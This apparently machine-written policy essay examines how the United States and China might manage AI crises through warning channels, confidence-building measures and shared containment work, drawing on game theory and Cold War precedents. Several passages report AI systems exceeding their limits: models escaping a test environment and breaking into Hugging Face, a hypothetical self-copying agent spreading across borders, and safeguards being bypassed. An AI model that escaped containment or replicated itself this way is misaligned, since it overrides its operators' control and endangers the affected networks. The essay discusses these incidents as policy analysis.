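# Managing Great-Power Competition over AI through Crisis Management and Division of Labour

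## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Crisis management with a division of labour is one proposal for how rival great powers should handle artificial intelligence (AI). A great power, or major power, is a state with the resources and reach to influence security well beyond its own region. In AI, the two that matter most are the United States and China. Under the proposal, they would keep competing to build better systems, but they would also warn each other of dangerous incidents, accept limited agreements that make their intentions easier to read, and share the work of containing a crisis. Alternatively, one power could try to get so far ahead that the others no longer matter, or the powers could hold each other back with threats or sign binding limits on what anyone may build.

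Few people state the proposal whole. Pieced together from diplomacy, international relations theory and recent writing on AI policy, it comes to four claims:

1. Rivalry over AI among the great powers will continue.
2. The worst outcomes of that rivalry would come through crises, in which an accident, an attack or a misreading pushes governments towards conflict within days or hours.
3. Standing channels for warnings, together with limited agreements, make such crises less dangerous.
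4. Several powers must share the work of preventing and containing these crises, because no single power or bloc can do it alone.

A person can accept some of these ideas and reject others. Many people who want a hotline between Washington and Beijing see no need for a division of labour. The claim about crises is also easier to doubt than it may seem. If the main harm of an AI race came slowly, through a little less safety testing each year, a hotline would do almost nothing to prevent it.

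### Crises, incidents and their management

An international crisis is a short period in which leaders see a threat to basic interests, limited time to respond and a raised chance of fighting. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. The definition goes back to the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, and specialists in both the United States and China use it. Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, found that Chinese experts took it from the American literature and that a standard text from China's National Defense University adopts it.

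Crisis management means taking steps to keep a crisis from becoming a war while each side protects its main interests. President Kennedy took such a step when he chose a naval blockade of Cuba over an air strike, since the blockade put pressure on Moscow and left time for a reply. The usual Chinese definition, as Johnston reports it, leaves room for trying to win the crisis. A state uses diplomatic, military and economic means to reach an advantageous position, cut its losses and get the adversary to compromise, without losing control.

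A confidence-building measure is a limited commitment that makes a rival's intentions easier to read, such as telling the other side about a missile test in advance. In a division of labour, different powers take responsibility for different parts of a shared task. For example, if an AI agent were copying itself through networks in several countries, the government of the country where its developer is based might obtain the technical details needed to stop it, while other governments removed it from machines in their own territory.

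That runaway agent would be an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. It would become a crisis if, for example, the government of a damaged country mistook the accident for an attack and had only a few hours to decide how to respond.

### The powers and their rivalry

At the end of 2026, the United States and China are well ahead of all other states in AI. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that no other state can secure independent access to every layer of AI production, from chips and energy to data, talent and models, however much it spends. These states must therefore choose between kinds of dependence. Openly released models improve their position, because they have tended to catch up within months with frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Some middle powers, such as South Korea and the Netherlands, also have real influence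 on particular questions, though they lack a great power's reach.

The evidence that the rivalry will continue comes mostly from what governments say and do. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes both countries as putting national advantage ahead of cooperation. Several writers think the idea of a race is wrong. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. Babic and Wong (2026) call "AI race" a misnomer, since a two-party race normally needs a prize that the two sides cannot both enjoy. These objections may well be right, but governments can compete hard even when there is nothing to win.

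*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications, along with policy documents, and collects critics' charges that the phrase "AI cold war" exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves the interests of technology firms and defence contractors, and encourages the militarisation it describes. If the critics are right, officials who plan around permanent rivalry help to make it permanent. This criticism applies to the proposal, but less than to most plans built on rivalry, because a warning channel would do no harm if the powers later became friendly.

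### Why both powers may choose haste

The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why such rivalries persist. As Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, many of the things a state does to make itself safer unintentionally make other states less safe. The others respond, and the first state reads their response as a threat. In what Jervis calls the spiral model, misunderstanding speeds this up because neither side sees how its own conduct looks to the other. Something similar seems to be happening in AI. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem.

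Two powers can get into this position without either being aggressive. Suppose each must choose between caution (testing a new system thoroughly and holding it back if the tests go badly) and haste (deploying it first). The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Power A's ranking first in each pair.

| | Power B chooses caution | Power B chooses haste |
|---|---|---|
| **Power A chooses caution** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
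| **Power A chooses haste** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 from caution and 4 from haste, because haste gives it the lead. If B is hasty, A gets 1 from caution, since it falls behind and is still exposed to B's accidents, and 2 from haste. So A does better with haste whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both choose haste and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both were cautious.

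Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). In their account, Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, while Beijing fears that slowing down would leave it further behind. They see the same dilemma in disclosure: a laboratory that reports a failure makes everyone safer, but it bears the burden alone and may show attackers where to strike.

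The rankings are an assumption, though, and the result changes if one pair of them does. Suppose a hasty system might fail disastrously for its owner too, so that a lone lead is worth 3 and mutual caution is worth 4. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Now A does best by matching B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will be cautious, and treat the numbers as amounts rather than mere ranks. Then:

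- caution is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- haste is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Caution is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Below that, A hurries out of fear alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for caution and 2 + 2*p* for haste, so haste is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*.

Whether reassurance can work depends on which of these games the two governments are playing. In a stag hunt, a confidence-building measure can change what a rival does just by raising *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, reassurance changes nothing, and only a change in the payoffs will help, such as a penalty or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that would affect both *p* and the payoffs. Its shared warning signs would let each side see what the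 other was doing, and its enforceable brakes would make haste less attractive. Nobody has measured the payoffs, and officials in the two capitals may well rank the outcomes differently.

The proposal mainly tries to make mutual haste less bad, since two hasty powers are better off if they warn each other. It does not depend on the powers escaping mutual haste. But making a race safer also makes racing more attractive. In the stag hunt, if a channel raised the value of mutual haste from 2 to 2.5 and left everything else alone, A would need *p* to be above 0.6 for caution to be the better choice. This is a real objection, though the effect might be small because a channel would presumably make the other outcomes safer as well.

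Deterrence theorists offer a rival explanation of how wars start, blaming aggressive states and defenders who fail to make credible threats against them. Jervis contrasts 1914, when threats and insecurity may have brought on war, with 1939, when British conciliation did. If either Washington or Beijing were bent on overturning the existing order, reassurance could encourage it to push harder. But Jervis argues that even when an adversary is highly aggressive, mutual fear of surprise attack can cause a war that neither side wants. Cooperation with such an adversary is therefore still possible, but there is less room for it.

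### A shared interest between enemies

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, gave modern form to the idea that enemies can cooperate over their weapons while remaining enemies. They wrote that the military relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Michael Krepon quotes the passage in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) and calls theirs the most widely used definition of arms control. The definition rests on rivals' shared interests in avoiding a war that neither side wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

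Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that Schelling and Halperin, who were not aiming for a disarmed world, thought arms control could mean more of some weapons as well as fewer, and could rest on tacit understandings as well as treaties. They also thought it could help avoid false alarms and crises in which neither side can bear to withdraw. The AI proposal has similar aims and faces the same political difficulty. Jervis recalls that in the late 1950s an American who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked sounding "soft on Communism".

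Even hardliners accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something. Schelling and Halperin made the more surprising claim that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where most people expected the sharpest conflict. The equivalent claim for AI would be that the United States and China have the most to discuss about their most dangerous systems.

It is unclear how far the parallel holds. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay from May 2026, revisits Schelling to examine whether America and China, as technological superpowers, can learn from how Washington and Moscow avoided nuclear war. An important difference is that everybody in 1961 knew what a hydrogen bomb did, whereas leaders who disagree about how dangerous an AI system is may not recognise that they have a common interest.

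### What crisis management requires

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, worked out what governments have to do for crisis management to succeed. His requirements come down to four:

- **Limited aims.** A state that asks for one specific thing gives its rival something it can concede.
- **Limited means.** Each side holds back from force that would leave the other no choice but to escalate, that is, to raise the intensity or scope of the conflict.
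- **Time to think.** Leaders slow the pace of military moves so that the other side can consider a message and answer it.
- **Clear signals.** Actions have to match words, or a precaution will look like preparation for an attack.

In an AI incident, limited aims might mean asking for a runaway agent to be shut off without demanding access to the laboratory that built it. Limited means would rule out a retaliatory cyberattack while the cause was still unknown. These applications to AI are inferred, but the principles behind them have support in both the United States and China. Johnston describes a joint project in which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a Chinese foundation for strategic studies had accepted a common list by 2007. Its principles included communicating clearly and constantly, pursuing limited goals, issuing no ultimatums and letting the adversary back down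 without losing face.

Johnston also found less encouraging views. Two specialists at the National Defense University held that the standard principles stop applying once a crisis threatens China's "core interests", and that China should then use resolute methods, including force if necessary. Some Chinese writers also want to confine a crisis to the states directly involved, because third parties bring their own interests and reduce China's freedom of action. That preference is hard to reconcile with the claim that several powers must share the work. It is not absolute, since the same specialists see a useful role for China as a third party in crises over North Korea.

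The historical record supports crisis management, with a large qualification. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, thought it remarkable that every American–Soviet confrontation, from Berlin to Cuba to the Middle East, had ended without a shooting war between the two countries' forces. But he gave most of the credit to the shared fear of nuclear war, and less to the rules of prudence the two sides had learned. He noted that they had been better at managing crises than at avoiding them. He also noted that knowing the requirements of crisis management does not ensure that anyone will meet them.

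Stress is part of the trouble. George reported that moderate stress tends to improve performance, while severe or prolonged stress damages judgement. Leaders often recover if they have time. When President Truman learned that China had entered the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents and only then settled down to deal with the crisis. An AI-enabled cyberattack that unfolds in minutes might not give leaders time to recover.

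Leaders may also lack control over events on their own side. At the height of the Cuban crisis, a Soviet officer on the island had an American U-2 spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. Kennedy could not be sure that Khrushchev had not ordered it. Jervis writes that the incident convinced Kennedy the situation was too dangerous to continue. The shootdown is probably the closest Cold War parallel to an AI system that exceeds its instructions.

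### What great powers owe the rest

Schelling and George explain why two rivals might cooperate in a crisis. The idea that they have a duty to do so comes from another tradition, best known from the work of the Australian scholar Hedley Bull. In *The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of his book *The Anarchical Society*, Bull (1977) argues that great powers hold their position partly through military strength and partly by right, because other states recognise a special role for them. Alexander Astrov, writing for E-International Relations, quotes Bull's account of that role, in which great powers "manage their relations with one another in the interest of international order" and use their superior strength over other states, either alone or together through regular consultation and informal agreement.

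Ben Zala, who opened the forum *Contemporary Great Power Relations*, divides great-power management into three kinds of work. Great powers avoid war among themselves through crisis management, settle smaller states' crises before they spread, and lead on problems that threaten everyone. These responsibilities come with special rights, such as a privileged seat in international bodies. A minimal version only prevents war between the powers. An AI agreement limited to warnings would be minimal, whereas a shared effort to contain incidents in third countries would involve all three kinds of work.

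The tradition is less reassuring than this suggests. According to a review of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull was describing what great powers could do for order, not claiming that they usually do it or even that they should. Zala adds that peace among large states may harm smaller ones, and asks whether better relations between Washington and Beijing could lead to a modern "partition of Poland" in which Southeast Asian countries lose out. In AI, the equivalent might be a bargain that kept the two leading powers safe from each other and left everyone else to deal with the damage.

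Bull's argument also lacks a division of labour, because it gives great powers a common responsibility without specifying what each should do.

### Who argues for it

Zhang and Du come closest to the whole proposal. They expect the race to continue and say the United States can gain from cooperation without trusting China, sharing frontier models with it or slowing down. They want both governments to take on the narrow task of containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before these spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains. They also give middle powers a stake in this task, which brings them close to the idea of a division of labour.

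Others share parts of this position. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), a former US national security adviser, accepts intense competition but argues that neither side should race ahead without engaging the other on the gravest risks. Wagman shares the premise that trust is unnecessary, although enforceable brakes would move the powers some way towards binding limits. The US and Chinese governments acted on one element in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

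Chatham House agrees that states should prepare now for an AI-driven crisis, but mainly because the aftermath is perhaps the only time when rapid progress on global rules will be possible. Its paper also comes closest to proposing a division of labour. It suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border incidents. These tasks go to international institutions. The further idea that the United States, China and other powers should each take on a named part of the work seems to have no prominent advocate and is best regarded as a reconstruction.

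## Whether one power or bloc could manage AI crises alone

The claim that no single power can manage an AI crisis can mean three things. One power might lack the means to stop an incident, such as control of the machines involved. It might lack the information to know what had happened. Or it might have both, but other governments would not accept its decisions. These problems have different remedies, since more chips would help a power that lacked means but would not convince a rival that thinks it is lying.

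### Who controls what

Most of the figures below come from three surveys: Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Späth covers rare earths and lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The ranking of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, comes from *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. "Compute" means computing power.

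| Part of AI | Leader | Position in 2025 and 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | United States | 72% of the AI compute added since 2022; China has about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Chip design | United States | Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute | Stanford HAI |
| Chip manufacture | Taiwan | One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip | Stanford HAI |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron has the rest | Rhodium Group |
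| Lithography machines | Netherlands | One company, ASML, supplies almost all of them | Späth |
| Rare earths | China | About 90% of refining | Späth |
| Closed models | United States | Every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 | Rhodium Group |
| Open-weight models | China | The top four in November 2026 | Artificial Analysis |

The American lead in compute is large on any estimate. In an earlier count of large chip clusters by Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the total in May 2025 and China had 15%. The gap in chips may widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1% through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory.

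But much of this strength belongs to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of it also depends on allies. Washington can press the Dutch government over ASML's exports because the machines contain American components, but no American firm can yet replace ASML. The strongest actor today is therefore a bloc led by the United States. China might one day manage without partners, since Rhodium Group concludes that it is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency.

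The lead in models is a matter of months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated a gap of about eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

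Whichever figure is right, a dangerous ability first seen in a closed American model will probably be free to download within about a year, unless developers stop releasing weights. Beijing may also come to want them to stop, as Rhodium Group expects it to grow less keen on open releases as models become more dangerous.

### The means to act

America's advantage in chips is better evidence that it will be ahead in AI in several years than that it could manage a crisis alone. Some analysts think the advantage is decisive. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". TSMC depends on equipment from America and its allies, so Washington can further restrict China's chip supply whenever it takes the race seriously enough. But an embargo does not affect chips that are already running, and a crisis may last only days.

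China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for magnets made anywhere in the world containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, then suspended the rules for a year under a trade truce. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. A mutual embargo would therefore hurt China more, but neither government could expect to calm a crisis by starting one.

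A government can act alone and quickly when it controls access to a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) recounts. Someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards days after its launch. The order led to a shutdown that cut off every user, and it did not need any foreign government's agreement. It worked because the models ran on servers the company controlled. A government cannot shut off downloaded models in this way, and users of the Hugging Face platform downloaded Chinese models more than two billion times in 2025.

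The tasks in managing an AI crisis divide along similar lines. The division below is inferred from how models and networks work and where governments have legal authority.

| Task | Can one power do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Withdraw a model that its own company hosts | Yes |
| Patch its own government's networks | Yes, though perhaps not quickly |
| Test a model that a rival has released | Yes |
| Find a software flaw and write the repair | Often |
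| Cut off computing that a runaway agent has rented | Only from companies under its authority |
| Get the repair installed on machines abroad | No, it can only offer it |
| Remove running copies of an agent from machines abroad | No, unless it breaks into them |
| Inspect a rival's laboratory | No |
| Delete weights that people abroad have downloaded | No |
| Make a rival believe its account of the cause | No |

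Unlike the other tasks that one power cannot do alone, deleting downloaded weights does not support the case for sharing the work, because even all the powers together could not be sure of finding every copy. Removing running copies does support it. A modest precedent is the removal of PlugX, malware that the US Justice Department traced to hackers working for the Chinese state. In January 2025 the department announced that the FBI had deleted it from about 4,200 computers, all in the United States because the court's warrants reached no further. French police had led the wider operation, and other countries cleaned up their own machines.

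A more recent case, from 2026, is harder to interpret. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Rhodium Group, Hugging Face first tried to use closed commercial models in its response, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests. It then contained the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it ran on its own machines. A Chinese model therefore helped to resolve an American accident, but Hugging Face needed neither Beijing's permission nor cooperation between governments. If the best defensive tools are free to download, one power can use another's tools without sharing the work of managing a crisis.

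Force might also fill some of the gaps. A state with a large enough lead in cyber capabilities could perhaps disable a rival's data centre remotely. But the rival would see that as an attack, so the state would still lack a way to act inside the rival's territory without making the crisis worse.

### What one power can know

Governments can learn a lot about a rival's model once it is public. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and British and American government testers published their findings a week later. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a test with 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run its own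 code on the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. During a crisis, results like these would help officials judge whether a public Chinese model could have carried out a particular attack.

They would reveal nothing about a laboratory's unreleased models or how it was using its chips. Even the number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute unless it makes sellers check their customers' identities.

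Governments are also often poorly informed at home. Chatham House notes that regulators mostly rely on what developers choose to report. Beijing cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. In the first hours after an incident, one laboratory's records would probably be the best evidence of what an agent did and on whose instructions. Hugging Face had to fight off its intruder before it knew where the intruder came from. If the victim had been a Chinese state bank, officials in Beijing would have had to guess the attack's origin while OpenAI's records were in California.

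Better AI could weaken this part of the argument. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese security firm 360, describes China's position since Anthropic's Mythos arrived as "one-way transparency", meaning that the United States can see and exploit weaknesses in Chinese systems while China cannot see America's. A power with that advantage might simply read its rival's records. But showing those records as evidence would reveal how it got them, a problem intelligence services know well.

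### Whether others would accept its decisions

In October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed the Security Council photographs of the missile sites in Cuba, which helped to persuade other governments. The Soviet government already knew about the missiles because it had put them there. An AI accident could be harder to explain, because the government of the country where it began might not know what had happened, and the victim could not easily tell whether that government was ignorant or lying. Chatham House thinks the general conditions for settling such disputes are getting worse, because countries increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence.

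The June shutdown took effect without needing anyone abroad to approve of it. Acceptance matters when other people have to do something, such as install a repair, switch off infected machines, or hold back from retaliating. Imposing a decision also has drawbacks. Rhodium Group reports that the June shutdown angered industry and middle powers and made open-weight models more attractive, since nobody can revoke them. If so, each American shutdown moves some users to models that cannot be shut down.

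The same problem arises inside a bloc. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would force firms in allied countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted chipmaking equipment in China. Washington would have little need for such a law if its allies reliably agreed with it. A bloc has more resources than any of its members, but it needs their consent to use those resources, and it is no better placed than a single power to convince a rival outside it.

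### The case for a leader

None of this proves that sharing the work would go better. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that order needs a leader, using the example of a crisis that several powers tried to manage together. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he concluded that the slump that began in 1929 went so deep and lasted so long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, go on lending abroad when others stopped, and supply cash to banks in a panic. This was expensive for the stabiliser but useful to everyone, so each country had a reason to wait for another to do it.

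Austria's largest bank got into trouble in May 1931. Central banks took more than two weeks to assemble a first international credit, which ran out within days. France then made further help conditional on Austria dropping a planned customs union with Germany. The panic spread to Germany and later to London. Kindleberger concluded that the world needed one stabiliser rather than a committee. This is an awkward precedent for the proposal, since an AI agent could spread much faster than a bank run and rivals would be just as tempted to attach conditions to their help.

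The Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995 also seems to support the case for one power taking the lead. In January 1993 mediators for the United Nations and the European Community proposed a peace plan, which the Bosnian Serbs rejected. In 1994 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany proposed a map that gave 49% of the country to the Serbs and 51% to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats. The Bosnian Serbs rejected that as well. Peacekeepers could not protect the towns the UN had declared safe, and in July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys from one of them, Srebrenica.

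That summer the Clinton administration took over the diplomacy and put Richard Holbrooke in charge. NATO began bombing the Bosnian Serb army at the end of August, while Croatian and Bosnian government troops were taking territory. On 1 November the presidents of Serbia, Croatia and Bosnia arrived at an air force base near Dayton, Ohio. After three weeks of talks under heavy American pressure, they reached an agreement that ended the war.

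American leadership was decisive at Dayton, but the United States did not act alone. The settlement kept the 51 to 49 division from the failed joint plan. A European and a Russian diplomat co-chaired the talks. Americans made up about a third of the 60,000 troops who enforced the agreement, a Russian brigade served alongside them, and a former Swedish prime minister led the civilian side.

The parties at Dayton were also weak enough for the United States to coerce. NATO could bomb the Bosnian Serbs, and Serbia badly wanted relief from sanctions. Nobody could coerce the United States or China that way. Dayton is therefore a good model for an AI crisis in a smaller country, such as a criminal attack on Southeast Asian banks, where one power might well take the lead and the others follow. It is much less useful when the other great power is a party to the dispute.

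### Cooperation without a dominant power

The American political scientist Robert Keohane gave the best-known reply to Kindleberger in *After Hegemony* (1984). American dominance of the world economy had declined in the 1970s, yet the rich market economies went on cooperating. Keohane argued that international institutions make agreements easier to reach, help governments see what their partners are doing, and give governments a reputation to protect. Institutions are also easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlive the dominance that produced them. He accepted that a dominant power helps cooperation to start, but held that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

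A simple example shows where the two arguments differ. Suppose that an unchecked incident would cost the world 100 and that stopping it would cost 30. A state that expected to suffer 40% of the damage would save 40 by spending 30, so it would act alone, like Kindleberger's leader, and everyone else would benefit for free. If the most exposed state expected only 25% of the damage, it would save 25 by spending 30, so it would not act alone. But two such states could split the cost, each spending 15 to save 25. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that small groups can replace a single leader in roughly this way.

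This is another stag hunt, because neither state would pay the full cost alone, so neither gains by leaving it to the other. The institutions Keohane describes give each state confidence that the other will contribute. The numbers are invented, and the United States might well expect enough damage from a major AI incident to act by itself. Even then, the calculation assumes that money is enough, and no amount of American spending would get inspectors into a laboratory in Beijing.

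Keohane's evidence was mixed. The United States led oil-importing countries in creating the International Energy Agency in 1974. When Iran's revolution cut supplies in 1979, the agency did little to stop its members from bidding against each other for oil. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, it did better by encouraging them to draw on their stocks. Keohane's argument is also stronger on keeping cooperation going than on getting two rivals to begin, because he was writing about allies who had inherited many institutions from the years of American dominance. The United States and China have inherited almost no such institutions for AI, and Chatham House finds no existing institution that looks suited to a global AI crisis.

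### Who makes the claim, and why

Chinese leaders often say that no country can solve global problems alone, as Xi Jinping told the World Economic Forum in January 2021. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on it. China trails at the frontier and is short of chips, so it gains from any rule that limits the leading country or widens access. It can be less willing to share when it holds the advantage. Al Majalla cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some of the country's advanced AI.

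Russian officials have even more to gain from the claim, because it would give them a say that their AI industry would not. None of the 12 open-weight models that Artificial Analysis lists is Russian. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. On 4 February 2022, 20 days before Russia invaded Ukraine, he and Xi issued a joint statement that welcomed a multipolar world and condemned states that act unilaterally.

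American officials mostly reject the claim that no power can manage AI alone. President Trump introduced the July 2025 action plan with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. As the AI leader, the United States has little interest in rules that would constrain it. Yet the administration accepts something close to that claim when discussing cost. Its 2025 National Security Strategy says the days of America holding up the world order like Atlas are over, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called a world with one dominant power an anomaly.

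The claim may still be true, but these motives suggest that governments use it mainly to restrain others or make them pay, so a diplomat who repeats it commits his country to very little.

### The claim that holds up

One power can often manage an AI incident alone if the model runs on servers owned by that power's companies and the damage is within its borders. With help from allies, it can lead the response to a crisis in a third country. But it cannot safely end a crisis alone when copies of an AI agent are running on a rival's territory, or when the rival suspects that an accident was an attack.

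In those cases it needs the rival to do something, perhaps as little as answering a question, switching off some machines, or waiting a few hours before retaliating. A longer American lead in chips would not remove this need, because it comes mainly from what the rival knows and believes. The need would disappear only if one power could see into the other's systems and disable them at will without fearing retaliation.

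## Deciding which AI events need handling between governments

Most AI failures never concern a foreign ministry. When a company's agent deletes the wrong database, the company restores a backup and apologises to its customers. Governments that had promised to warn each other about AI events would need to identify the few that could cause conflict between powers, and do so early, when they had the least information.

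### How an AI event becomes a crisis

At least six kinds of event could do it. Some have close precedents, while others are mostly conjecture.

The most familiar kind of event is an autonomous weapon hitting the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which could identify and engage targets with little human involvement, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the Tornado for an incoming missile. Britain was an ally and accepted that it was an accident. If the aircraft had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American explanation it could not check. Such incidents seem less dangerous when they destroy a machine without killing anyone. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said,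 killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Cyber intrusions are easier to misread, because the victim sees so little. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, someone broke into a series of American military networks. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were teenagers in California and Israel. When AI runs the intrusion, the nationality of the model is another misleading clue. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, so anyone who looked only at the model would have blamed Americans. If investigators trace an attack on a power company to a rival's model or servers, officials could assume that the rival's government ordered it and retaliate before anyone has checked.

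An AI model might also spread across borders without anyone ordering it to. A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Both companies are based in the United States, so diplomats did not have to get involved. If the agents had spread to Chinese machines, OpenAI would probably have spent the first hours trying to fix the problem quietly, perhaps without telling the US government. Chinese investigators would then have found the agents before Washington called, and would have taken its silence as a sign of guilt.

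False warnings of nuclear attack leave governments the least time to respond. In November 1979, a training tape loaded into the live system showed American officers a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip set off similar alarms. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite alarm to be false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to be much larger. An AI system that merged sensor readings into one confident assessment might hide the kind of detail that made him doubt the alarm. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president who acted on a false warning would still meet that condition. A rival could help by confirming that it had launched nothing, but only if it knew about the alarm. Militaries are reluctant to disclose such alarms.

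Stolen model weights would cause trouble more slowly. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the victim may find out months later or never. A victim that does find out has to assume that its rival can run its best model without safeguards. In a milder case, on 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Lim and Kok report that China called the charge groundless. Senior officials from the two countries still met 12 days later and agreed to keep talking about AI safety. Great powers have long spied on each other, and they may be able to tolerate theft by a rival government. Theft by a criminal group would be a better reason for one government to call the other, because both would be at risk.

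Finally, a power's technical success could cause a crisis. If it secretly found a way to break its rival's codes, rumours might reach the rival. The rival might not be able to tell how far the work had got, assume the worst and be tempted to act while it still could, perhaps by sabotage. Governments have responded to similar fears about nuclear programmes in different ways. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, whereas American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it.

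### The four phases of a military crisis

Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, offers a more systematic account. It came out of a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases:

1. **Initiation.** An AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way.
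2. **Action.** The military platform does something that another state can observe.
3. **Effect.** The action harms people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment.
4. **Response.** The harmed state limits the damage at home, fights the forces it holds responsible, or retaliates.

Sisson lists three types of technical failure: a model error that engineers can identify, a model error that they cannot, and a signal distorted by natural causes such as conditions in space. Sisson also lists four types of use, in which a government's forces either disrupt or destroy something, on purpose or by accident.

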